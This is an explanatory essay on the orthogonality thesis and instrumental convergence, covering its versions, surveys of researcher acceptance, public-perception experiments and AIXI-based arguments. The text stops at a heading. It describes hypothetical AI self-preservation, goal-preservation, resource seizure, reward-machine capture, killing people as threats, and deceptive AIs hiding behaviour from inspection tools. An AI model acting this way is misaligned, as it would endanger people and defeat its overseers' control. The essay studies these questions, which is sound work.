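# The orthogonality thesis: how widely AI safety researchers accept it, and the evidence for and against

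## What the orthogonality thesis claims, and its four versions

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence does not determine its ultimate goals. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford University, named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). On his view, a machine could outdo every human being at science, engineering and persuasion while its only ultimate goal was to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. The thesis became a starting point for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, because it implies that engineers can't rely on intelligence alone to make a machine benevolent.

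People who argue over the thesis often have different claims in mind. Some mean only that a highly intelligent machine with terrible goals could exist. Others make the much stronger claim that knowing how intelligent a machine is doesn't help predict its goals. An argument that settles the weaker claim may not settle the stronger one.

### Bostrom's statement

Bostrom claimed that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could, at least in theory, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out the steps to a given end), which doesn't include good judgement about which ends are worth having. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. If a student crams for an exam to become a doctor, and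 wants to be a doctor to relieve suffering, then relieving suffering is the final goal, while passing the exam and becoming a doctor are instrumental goals.

The stock illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a highly capable agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Such an agent might study metallurgy, earn money and charm investors, all as instrumental goals. Bostrom also imagined AIs that want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. He used absurd examples because he was arguing against the habit of picturing a clever machine as a clever person. He wrote that all human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds, where even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so one could guess that it cared about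 food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

Bostrom's companion claim, instrumental convergence, helps explain why a paperclip maximizer could be dangerous. He argues that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, including survival, keeping their final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare such agents to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all stop for fuel. An agent that wants paperclips next year will probably get more of them if it still exists then, and matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

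Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. Bostrom considered an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could acquire more resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as there was nothing it preferred to do. He allowed for exceptions, claiming only that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these instrumental goals. The orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that is indifferent to people, and instrumental convergence explains why such an AI could kill them, since people are both a possible threat to it and a source of raw material.

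### The qualifications

The phrase "more or less" covers several exceptions that Bostrom listed. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent counts as having a goal only if the goal is connected to its decision-making, and that connection takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. An agent that could rewrite itself and had an "urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long.

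In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended the thesis but conceded that "taken literally" it is false. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient, or of impressing people who would like the agent to be less efficient. Other goals are too long for any agent that has them to function intelligently, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. Armstrong therefore argued for a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal has a feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

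*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that, strictly speaking, the exceptions to the orthogonality thesis refute it. The essay notes that Bostrom called the constraints "weak" in his 2012 paper, but that in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he kept the exceptions, dropped that word, and wrote that they must not obscure "the independence of intelligence and motivation". The essay objects that small agents cannot represent huge regions of the space of goals, and that many other goals undermine whoever pursues them.

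The objection is right about the number of possible goals. An agent with finite memory can hold only finitely many goals, and infinitely many others are too long for it, so "almost any goal" can only mean almost any goal that fits in its memory. But the exceptions are not the cases people were worried about. A highly capable AI has plenty of memory, and the goal of making paperclips is short and doesn't refer to intelligence. The essay ends by granting that final goals may vary far more among possible intelligences than human intuition suggests, which is most of what Bostrom's argument needed.

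Bostrom's most important qualification for AI safety is in a footnote, where he explained that he meant logical possibility. He wrote that it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) some particular goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects human beings. Even a fair coin landing heads a thousand times in a row is logically possible. So the thesis leaves open how hard it is to build an AI with good goals and how hard it is to end up with a bad one. Bostrom did remark that an AI devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one with humane values, but that is a separate claim about engineering and needs its own evidence.

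### Four claims under one name

At least four claims now go by the name of orthogonality.

The *possibility claim* is the weakest, and the closest to Bostrom's text:

> For almost every pair (*c*, *g*) of a capability level *c* and a final goal *g*, some possible agent has both.

The thesis requires only one possible design for each pair of intelligence level and goal, however exotic or unlikely to be built. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, drew two practical lessons from it in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. The first is that it is possible to build a nice AI. The second is that people may try to build one and fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord. People who read the thesis as a prediction of doom tend to forget the first lesson.

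The *no-extra-cost claim* is Yudkowsky's strong form. Let *U* be a rule that scores outcomes, for instance by how many paperclips they contain:

> The cost of an agent that wants *U* is no more than the cost of searching for ways to get a high *U*.

Yudkowsky explained the claim with a story about aliens who offer to pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would produce and looking for plans that produce many. Yudkowsky argued that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same questions and needs no further machinery. The claim would be false if engineers had to prevent a paperclip maximizer from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and if doing so made it less intelligent than an agent that makes paperclips for money. Even then, it could still be possible to build a paperclip maximizer.

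On this view, a goal can still be hard or impossible to achieve. For example, no agent can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. To keep the claim from being true by definition, Yudkowsky allowed for difficulty only in the search for actions in the outside world. If an agent found it unusually difficult to keep wanting paperclips, or to design a successor that wanted them, that would count against his claim. He did not claim this about every type of machine. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design, can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to convert into an agent that cares about diamonds in the outside world.

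In the discussion below the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky proposed that the claim would hold if a paperclip maximizer could reach about the same level of technology as any other agent with equal resources and, say, 95 per cent of its cognitive efficiency. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter test, in which any gap in efficiency shrinks towards zero as systems grow more sophisticated. The difference hardly matters for safety, because an agent that is five per cent less efficient could still be very dangerous.

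The *independence claim* is about statistics:

> P(*g* | *c*) ≈ P(*g*)

The claim is that the probability of an agent having goal *g* is nearly the same whether or not we know its capability *c*. If so, learning how capable an agent is tells us almost nothing about its goals. Unlike the possibility claim, this one can be judged true or false only for a specified population of agents. The answer might differ between all the programs that a computer could run and the AIs that companies will train over the next ten years.

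Bostrom used "orthogonal" in a geometrical sense. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. Statisticians often use the word for variables that do not correlate, so readers may take the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. But perpendicular axes do not determine where actual agents fall on the graph. A doctor can plot patients' height against their weight on perpendicular axes, and taller patients will still tend to be heavier.

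Bostrom's own exceptions weaken a strict independence claim. If small minds cannot hold complicated goals, then learning that a mind is small lowers the chance that its goal is complicated. His remark that simple goals are easier to build is compatible with independence, because it concerns which goals are common overall, and a goal can be equally common at every level of capability. He also wrote that one could predict an AI's goals from what its designers wanted, if they were competent, or from the human brain they had copied, if they had made it that way.

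The *training claim* is the practical version:

> For systems from a given training method, P(good goals | *c*) does not approach 1 merely because *c* rises.

"Merely" here means that capability rises while the method and the developers' care stay the same. The question is whether good goals then become nearly certain. Armstrong thought that for AI designers the thesis meant roughly that high intelligence does not guarantee positive goals, so the designers must work to instil them. Yudkowsky's unfinished notes at the end of the Arbital entry contain a similar claim, which he called implementation dependence. It holds that the methods available to human developers are varied enough to produce both AIs that share human values and AIs that do not.

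The training claim could be true even if careful training gave 97 of every 100 AIs good goals at every level of capability. It could also be true if goals improved with capability up to a point and the improvement then leveled off. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement. They write that superintelligences built with current methods can end up with an enormous variety of final goals, and that researchers find these goals hard to predict or shape.

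### A worked example

Imagine 100 AIs, 50 of them weak and 50 strong. Of the weak ones, 25 are benign. Of the strong ones, 49 are.

The possibility claim is true because one of the 50 strong AIs is malign, so strength does not rule out malignity. The claim could still be true even if all 50 were benign, since a malign design that nobody has built may be possible.

The independence claim fails badly. An AI picked at random has a 74 per cent chance of being benign, but the chance is 98 per cent if the AI is strong and 50 per cent if it is weak. Learning that an AI is strong therefore raises the odds that it is benign from about 3 to 1 to 49 to 1. Someone who had heard that "the orthogonality thesis is true", and therefore ignored an AI's strength when guessing at its goals, would discard very good information.

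The same figures leave the other two claims open. The malign strong AI may have taken no more effort to build than the other strong AIs, which would fit the no-extra-cost claim, or it may have taken ten times as much, which would not. As for the training claim, the strong AIs might have better goals because they are more capable, or because their developers took more care over them. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing AIs that differ only in capability. Even if capability does improve goals, the effect might stop at 98 per cent, and whether that is good enough depends on what the remaining one in fifty is able to do.

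### The charge of equivocation

Critics within the effective altruism movement say that people defend the possibility claim and then rely on the independence claim. Philosophers call this a motte and bailey, after a type of medieval castle whose occupants retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked and returned to the more pleasant courtyard (the bailey) afterwards.

In conversation it goes something like this. A sceptic doubts that advanced AI is likely to be hostile, and an advocate answers that intelligence and goals are orthogonal. When pressed, the advocate shows that a hostile superintelligence is logically possible, which the sceptic never denied. The discussion then resumes as if an AI's goals were drawn at random from all possible goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival. That assumption makes disaster look almost certain, but nobody has argued for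 it. A more moderate position is that there is a substantial chance of bad goals and that caution is wise. The critics find this plausible, but they object that the logical possibility of a hostile superintelligence does nothing to support it.

The charge applies more to how people use the thesis than to the founding papers. Bostrom's footnote is explicit, but his wording added to the confusion. He wrote that intelligence and goals can "freely vary", and even the 2012 paper mentions their "independence". Armstrong's most cautious formulation, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, is also ambiguous. It could mean that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that intelligence barely affects which goals are likely. His arguments support the first reading.

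Opponents of the thesis also switch between versions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas evolved intelligence is tied to an organism's needs. If that is right, it is evidence against the independence claim, at least for evolved creatures, but it does not show that a paperclip maximizer is impossible. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), published two months earlier, presents the same thesis as a purely logical claim that an intelligent system can have any final goal without contradiction.

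Some critics specify which version they reject. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but rejected what he called the "practically-relevant version" of the thesis. He proposed a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead, which says that intelligence and goals can diverge widely, but that normally someone has to make an effort to separate them. This view is hard to reconcile with both the no-extra-cost claim and the independence claim. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace similarly accepted "logical orthogonality" but rejected "empirical orthogonality", the idea that arbitrary crude goals remain a plausible outcome of realistic training, self-modification and competition. Lumpenspace argued that the paperclip maximizer example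 shows that intelligence does not guarantee human values, but also leads people to assume, without argument, that such a crude goal would survive the agent's own reflection.

The defensible version of the thesis is weak, but it has had some use. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, has called the thesis trivial, false or meaningless, depending on the version. She considers it trivial as a claim about what is possible and false as a claim about how often particular pairings of intelligence and goals occur. *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* responds that the young Yudkowsky argued for building a superintelligence because it would work out the meaning of life and achieve it, then gave up that plan partly through thinking about orthogonality. The possibility claim cannot, however, refute a forecast that things will probably go well. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence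 necessarily moral?*, notes that someone could believe a superintelligence would very likely have good goals and still accept the thesis as Bostrom worded it, though such a belief goes against its spirit.

### Which version can serve as a default

LessWrong Wiki's *Orthogonality thesis* treats the thesis as the default position and places the burden of proof on anyone who argues that the range of possible AIs is limited.

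It seems fair to expect anyone who denies the possibility claim to argue for that view, because it requires sweeping negatives. They must say that for some goal *G* there can be no efficient real-world agent that pursues *G*. Armstrong pointed out that, if so, a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to design such an agent would have to fail. He added that no course of reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evolutionary pressure could produce one either.

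There is less reason to presume that the no-extra-cost claim is true, since it is itself a sweeping claim that no tractable goal makes an agent harder to build. Christiano objected that the Arbital entry argued for orthogonality without offering any plausible way in which it could be false. Yudkowsky's partial reply was that mathematicians can specify agents with unlimited computing power that accept any goal, so a critic has to explain why only the benevolent ones would still work with a practical amount of computing power. This shifts part of the burden of proof to critics, but both sides still have to argue their case.

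The independence claim needs evidence, because not knowing of a relationship between two things is different from knowing that there is none. Someone who knew nothing about how an AI was made might reasonably start by treating its capability as uninformative about its goals, but people rarely know so little about a real system. They know something about who built it, from what data and for which customers, and any of these facts could tie its goals to its capability. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* even calls it a category error to treat empirical orthogonality as the default.

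For the training claim, the burden of proof depends on what someone proposes to do. A developer who plans to rely on capability alone to produce good goals needs an argument that it will, just as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The training claim is only that capability doesn't guarantee good goals, so it can stand until someone makes that argument. Anyone who predicts that most capable AIs will have bad goals still has to provide evidence.

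## How many AI safety researchers accept the thesis, and which version

No one seems to have surveyed a representative sample of AI safety researchers on whether they accept the orthogonality thesis, or which version, so nobody can give a reliable percentage. The direct evidence is a statement by advocates about the people they know, an argument in a comment thread and two polls with fewer than twenty voters each. Larger surveys cover only related questions. This evidence suggests that nearly all safety researchers accept the possibility claim and doubt that capability guarantees good goals, but disagree about most of the rest.

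### The claim of consensus on Arbital

The Arbital entry on the thesis contains the most direct statement about acceptance, in a passage from about 2017. The passage covers only people who had looked into the question seriously and knew the more advanced arguments. It reports no known member of this group who thought that sufficiently capable AI systems automatically adopt human-friendly final goals, or who still believed that moral truths must motivate every mind that understands them.

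This evidence comes from committed advocates describing people they know. It doesn't cover philosophers in general, who have been surveyed separately. The entry condition may also leave out some dissenters, because people who find the whole subject misguided rarely study its advanced arguments, and an advocate may doubt that someone who remains unconvinced has understood them.

The statement is evidence of agreement on the possibility claim, and on the training claim in the sense that capability does not guarantee good values. It has no bearing on the independence claim, because a researcher could deny that capable AIs automatically become friendly and still expect values to improve a good deal as capability rises.

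By Arbital's test, someone can belong to the consensus while doubting the thesis. One commenter below the entry called the thesis "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they apply it. The commenter compared arguing from the huge number of possible minds to arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers. A theorem rules that out, and similar theorems might show that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. Yet the same commenter agreed that it would be unreasonable to think all powerful AIs must end up with one particular goal, which is enough to meet Arbital's test.

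### The dispute over 99 per cent

Arbital let readers assign a probability to a claim, and some of them, including Yudkowsky, gave the thesis 99 per cent. In a comment on the entry, Christiano (2015) was surprised by their confidence and asked what they were so confident about. The entry said that "arbitrarily intelligent" agents could have any goal. That phrase could include a crude search with unlimited computing power, or it could mean an agent that uses its resources as efficiently as any other agent could. He wrote that 99 per cent "seems clearly crazy" on the second reading.

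He would call the thesis "very likely" if an agent with an arbitrary goal needed to be only half as efficient as its rivals, and he would stay below 99 per cent even if efficiency did not matter at all. The only robust argument he saw was that idealized agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, and he found even that "a bit dicey". He listed some ways the thesis could fail, for example if systems that simply spread their own influence had a built-in advantage, but he put more weight on how little anyone understood the matter. He gave no figure of his own, but if "very likely" means 90 per cent, he thought the thesis ten times as likely to be wrong as Yudkowsky did.

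Yudkowsky replied that he had not chosen 99 per cent lightly, and suspected that the two of them were discussing different claims, which was partly true. They disagreed mainly about the no-extra-difficulty claim, but both thought the possibility claim at least very likely.

Christiano's doubts about the thesis did not make him more hopeful about AI. He remarked that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news, because human values were much more likely than a goal like making paperclips to handicap a powerful agent. He wondered whether he was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the technical problem of controlling AI, and whether his optimism came from faith in the people working on it.

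He also thought that little depended on the disagreement, and offered a toy model to show why. Two projects race, and the more productive one takes over the world. Luck makes productivity vary, with a standard deviation of a factor of two on a logarithmic scale. One project pursues human values and is 5 per cent less productive as a result. Its chance of winning is

> Φ( ln 0.95 / (√2 · ln 2) ) ≈ Φ(−0.05) ≈ 0.48

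where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The handicap costs the project two percentage points. A longer race or more competitors would raise the cost, and a little cooperation between the projects would lower it. Allowing for his other views, Christiano put the loss at tenths of a per cent, which he called "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

### Two polls on what the thesis means

About ten years after Bostrom named the thesis, one of the critics who accuse its advocates of equivocation ran two small polls within the effective altruism movement. The first asked what the thesis implies about intelligence and final goals. Of 16 voters, 14 chose "no relationship, or an extremely weak one". That looks like the independence claim, but a reader pointed out that "no relationship" could also mean that neither logically implies the other, which is closer to the possibility claim.

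The critic then ran a second poll with different wording, and 10 of 13 voters picked options about what is theoretically possible. The share who appeared to read the thesis as a claim of independence fell from 88 per cent to at most 23 per cent. The wording may not explain the whole drop. Early in the second poll, someone commented that a claim of no statistical relationship was clearly false, which probably discouraged others from choosing it. The critic concluded only that between 20 and 80 per cent of the movement's members who know the thesis take it to be the independence claim.

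Both polls were about what the thesis means, so a voter could pick either answer and think the thesis false. The voters were also not necessarily researchers. The polls are still a useful warning about surveys. If pollsters asked safety researchers "Do you accept the orthogonality thesis?", 90 per cent might say yes while agreeing with different claims.

### What larger surveys asked

In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which works on making AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on disputed questions in alignment. The first round, in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), included one statement close to the orthogonality thesis: "Partially aligned transformative AIs are likely to be stable under reflection." Tidmarsh gave the example of an AI that shares 70 per cent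 of our values in 2030 and still has those same values in 3030, after reflecting on them and interacting with the world.

Voters who agree with the statement accept that a very capable AI could think about its flawed values for a thousand years and keep them, which fits the thesis. But voters who disagree don't necessarily think AIs converge on good values, since, as Tidmarsh noted, values could also change for the worse. Voters gave a mixture of reasons in their comments, so an average of their votes would not measure belief in orthogonality. One thought values were very unlikely to stay the same, because an AI that keeps learning on the job might change in chaotic ways. Another disagreed because he thought an AI is either aligned or not, which would make "partially aligned" meaningless. A third leaned towards agreeing because he thought the world would probably not end.

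The second round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), came six weeks later and polled voters on 15 statements about subjects such as AI suffering, animal welfare and the usefulness of benchmarks. None was about whether AI values converge or whether capability improves them, so the round doesn't measure opinion on the thesis. One voter asked for a question on moral realism, to see whether moral realists answer the other questions differently.

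CaML counted 1,444 votes in this round, about 96 per statement, and also had 14 researchers answer privately. Among community voters, 84 per cent agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their internal workings. But the researchers were close to neutral on this statement, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The statement takes deceptive AIs as given, so it leaves open how likely a capable AI is to be deceptive.

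Even a well-chosen statement about orthogonality would have been hard to interpret. Howie Lempel pointed out in a comment on the results that about five of the 14 researchers seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, which is far from typical of the field, and CaML accepted the criticism. Vasco Grilo objected under CaML's original post that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how the terms were defined, and the polls on the meaning of orthogonality had the same problem.

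*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a more conventional survey of 111 AI experts, about 9 per cent of them safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Field did not ask about orthogonality, but two of the statements respondents rated were about the goals of future AIs. The table shows average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

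| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.39 |

Safety researchers were the most inclined to expect AIs with drives of their own. But their averages on all nine statements in the survey are exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven safety researchers answered. If four of the seven had answered one step higher on the scale for the first statement, their average would have matched the academics'. On the second statement, three people answering one step lower would have erased the difference.

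Neither statement tests the thesis. An engineer who expects AIs to remain tools can accept that a paperclip maximizer is possible but doubt that anyone will build one. The statement about self-preservation is closer to instrumental convergence. If a respondent who agrees with it means that advanced AIs will come to value survival for its own sake, the answer could even count against the independence claim, because capability would then help to predict a final goal. One respondent wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", but meant that current language models have broad understanding and no motivations of their own.

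Field's figures better show how few experts know the arguments. Some 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and only 21 per cent said they knew it well or fairly well. Among the people familiar with it, 29 per cent thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research causes some of the scepticism about AI risk, but the scepticism could equally explain the unfamiliarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Either way, the consensus Arbital describes among people who know the advanced arguments covers a small minority of AI experts.

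Interviews give a better idea of what safety researchers disagree about, though the main set is now old. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, when GPT-4 was the leading language model. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may not have given a view, because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and deliberately avoided philosophical arguments. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, was available, so the sample lacks the people most likely to hold the strong versions of the thesis.

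Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, was one of the two who rejected the takeover story. He argued that language models had not turned out to be "literal genies" that misread every request, since a few words are usually enough to get them to do what the user had in mind. He did think an AI could take over if a human ordered it to, which assumes that a highly capable AI can work towards a terrible end. He was therefore disputing predictions about what training will produce. Belrose, whom McLean also interviewed, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent and worried more about AI concentrating wealth and power in a few hands.

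### What the public expects

People outside the field tend to expect a more intelligent machine to be a more moral one. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered experiments with nearly 4,000 participants. Myers and Everett recruited the participants for the five main experiments online in the UK. In one of these, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, described as very high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants who read about high intelligence gave higher morality ratings than those who read about low intelligence.

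A second experiment, with 739 people, tested the effect of a sudden change in intelligence. Some participants rated an unintelligent Tom or OmegaAI, then read that a medical or technical breakthrough had made the character superhumanly intelligent, and rated the character again. Morality ratings rose more for the AI than for Tom, though they rose for both.

These participants might only have meant that a smarter machine would know more about morality, which nobody in the debate denies. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence, such as understanding norms and foreseeing harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and treat them fairly. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has, which is close to Bostrom's definition. In a before-and-after experiment with 362 people, a boost in intelligence raised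 expected moral competence the most, but it also raised expected moral motivation. The average rise in motivation was 1.07 standard deviations of the individual changes for the AI and 0.56 for Tom.

In the last experiment, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how the intelligence boost would change the agent, on a slider from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased". On average, participants again expected stronger moral motivation, this time to a similar degree for Tom and the AI. They expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. In the other experiments, the effect of intelligence on perceived danger was inconsistent.

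The participants treated intelligence as evidence of good motives, which conflicts with the independence claim but not with the possibility claim. The averages don't show what share of participants expected an improvement. Some may have assumed that developers would build in ethical behaviour, although the stories attributed the change to intelligence alone. People also don't always associate greater intelligence with virtue. Myers and Everett note earlier research in which people saw humans with technologically enhanced minds as less moral.

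Myers and Everett call the public's inference a "moral illusion", but grant that more capable current models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mostly to deliberate safety training. If they are right, someone who trusts the most capable chatbot most may be making a reasonable choice for a bad reason, and could make a serious mistake by trusting a capable model that had no such training.

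Even careful writers can switch between versions of the thesis, as Myers and Everett do in their article. They first say it is fully compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and morality. Two paragraphs later, they write that an AI's intelligence should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals, which is the independence claim. A researcher answering a one-line survey question could easily make the same slip.

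### Where researchers agree

The possibility claim is close to a consensus among AI safety researchers. The best evidence is that prominent critics of the thesis concede it. Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, and Belrose objects that the claim is too obvious to matter. The training claim seems to have similar support if it means only that greater capability does not guarantee good goals. Turner, for instance, based his optimism on how existing language models behave, and did not argue that any sufficiently clever AI must be good.

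Leading researchers disagree about the no-extra-cost claim, as the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano shows, but nobody has measured how many take each side. Many people in the effective altruism movement may think the thesis is the independence claim, yet critics attack that claim far more often than researchers defend it in its strict form. Researchers also disagree about whether AIs trained by current methods will probably have dangerous goals, a prediction that goes beyond all four claims.

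A better survey would ask about each claim separately, avoid the word "orthogonality", and tell respondents which population of AIs to consider.

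## The argument from planning programs that accept any goal

The main argument for the possibility claim comes from computer science. A planning program forecasts what each plan would lead to and ranks the results. A programmer can change how it ranks them without changing the forecasts. If this is also true of extremely capable planners, one of them could rank outcomes by how many paperclips they contain.

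### Swapping the score

For each plan *p*, the planner estimates the probability P(*o* | *p*) of every possible outcome *o*. A utility function *U* gives each outcome a score, and the planner picks the plan with the highest expected score:

> choose the *p* that maximizes Σₒ P(*o* | *p*) · *U*(*o*)

Suppose plan A is certain to yield 100 paperclips and save 5 lives. Plan B is certain to yield 20 paperclips, and has an even chance of saving 100 lives or none, so it saves 50 on average. The program chooses plan A if *U* counts paperclips (100 against 20) and plan B if *U* counts lives (50 against 5), using the same forecasts in both cases.

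The planner can use the same forecasts for a goal that combines paperclips and lives. If each life is worth *w* paperclips, plan A scores 100 + 5*w* and plan B scores 20 + 50*w*, so B scores higher once a life is worth more than about 1.8 paperclips. If a programmer put a minus sign in front of the number of lives, the planner would choose A because it saves fewer people, and would use the same medical knowledge to predict how many people each plan saves.

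The Arbital entry relates this to the philosopher David Hume's observation that statements about what ought to be don't seem to follow from statements about what is. A paperclip maximizer can choose its plans by answering only factual questions, such as how many paperclips each plan would produce.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that classical decision theory assumes this separation by making the variables for knowledge independent of those for utility. The formula is therefore no evidence that real minds work this way, but the possibility claim requires only that one design does. Armstrong agreed that the thesis is "trivially true" of an AI with an explicit utility function that programmers can replace. He added that neural networks and human beings have no such component, and most of his paper is about those harder cases.

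### AIXI, the ideal planner

The formula leaves open where good forecasts come from. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, answered this for an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power, which he called AIXI. It starts with no knowledge of its environment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* compares it to a scientist who builds up a model of the world by interacting with it. In each cycle AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program *q* that could have produced its experience so far, and chooses the policy *p* that maximizes

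> Σ_q 2^(−length of *q*) · (future reward that *p* would earn if *q* were the true environment)

Shorter programs get more weight, and a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times as much. Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats "universal AI", the theory to which AIXI belongs, as the endpoint of machine intelligence. Hutter is one of the report's 14 authors.

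This procedure is the same whatever the rewards are for. Armstrong argued that any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards the agent for achieving it. AIXI would then pursue that goal about as well as any agent could.

However, AIXI's final goal is the reward, and making paperclips is only a means to it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. If it could seize the machine that issues the rewards, it might stop making paperclips.

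Later versions replace the reward with a utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a general agent whose initial beliefs and utility function are separate inputs, with AIXI as a special case. Wyeth and Hutter proved that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function over the agent's history of actions and observations. "Continuous" means, roughly, that events in the very distant future barely affect the utility.

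Some goals that break this condition have no best policy. For example, an agent might want to press a button exactly once, as late as possible. Whatever day it picks, the next day would be better, but if it waits forever it fails completely. So "any goal" has exceptions even with unlimited computing power, but making paperclips for the next thousand years isn't one of them. A more serious limitation is that these utility functions score the agent's own experience, so an agent that wants its camera to show paperclips could be satisfied with a fake picture.

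AIXI is also impossible to build, because no computer can carry out its calculation. Hutter's limited version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for up to time *t* per cycle, so each cycle takes time of the order of *t* · 2^*l*. If *l* is 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, then 2^*l* is roughly 10^301.

Another problem is that AIXI is not part of the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, whom nothing in the game can alter. They studied a variant that treats its own actions as part of the world it predicts. If an adversary chose the actions, this variant could fail to learn even a trivially simple environment in which every observation repeats the agent's last action. A standard mathematical correction allowed it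 to learn deterministic environments. These are failures of prediction, so they would hamper a benevolent agent as much as a paperclip maximizer. They make AIXI a poor model of real agents, but they don't suggest that a more realistic agent could have only a narrower range of goals.

### From ideal agents to physical ones

Armstrong used a thought experiment to extend the argument from AIXI to machines that could exist. He imagined a super-agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal *G*, which designs the most effective AI for achieving *G* that could run in our universe. Anyone who says that no efficient real-world agent can have goal *G* must therefore say that even this super-agent would fail to produce one, as would human designers, reinforcement learning and evolution, which Armstrong also listed. He added that, on this view, a highly motivated human or alien society with ample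 resources could not achieve *G* itself.

He found all of these "extraordinarily strong claims". As he says, they follow from the first denial, so they show what else a denier must accept but aren't separate arguments against that denial.

The thought experiment has two weak points. First, Armstrong assumes that the super-agent can succeed, which is what a sceptic doubts, since even the best possible design for *G* might not be very good. Second, the best design for achieving *G* need not have *G* as its final goal. A super-agent that wanted paperclips might do better with an AI that craves praise, if it also arranged for paperclip makers to receive plenty of praise. The point about whole societies has a similar weakness, because people can work hard for a goal they don't care about if someone pays them. Their success would show that intelligence can serve *G*, but not that an intelligent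 agent can want *G* for its own sake.

### Being paid for paperclips and wanting them

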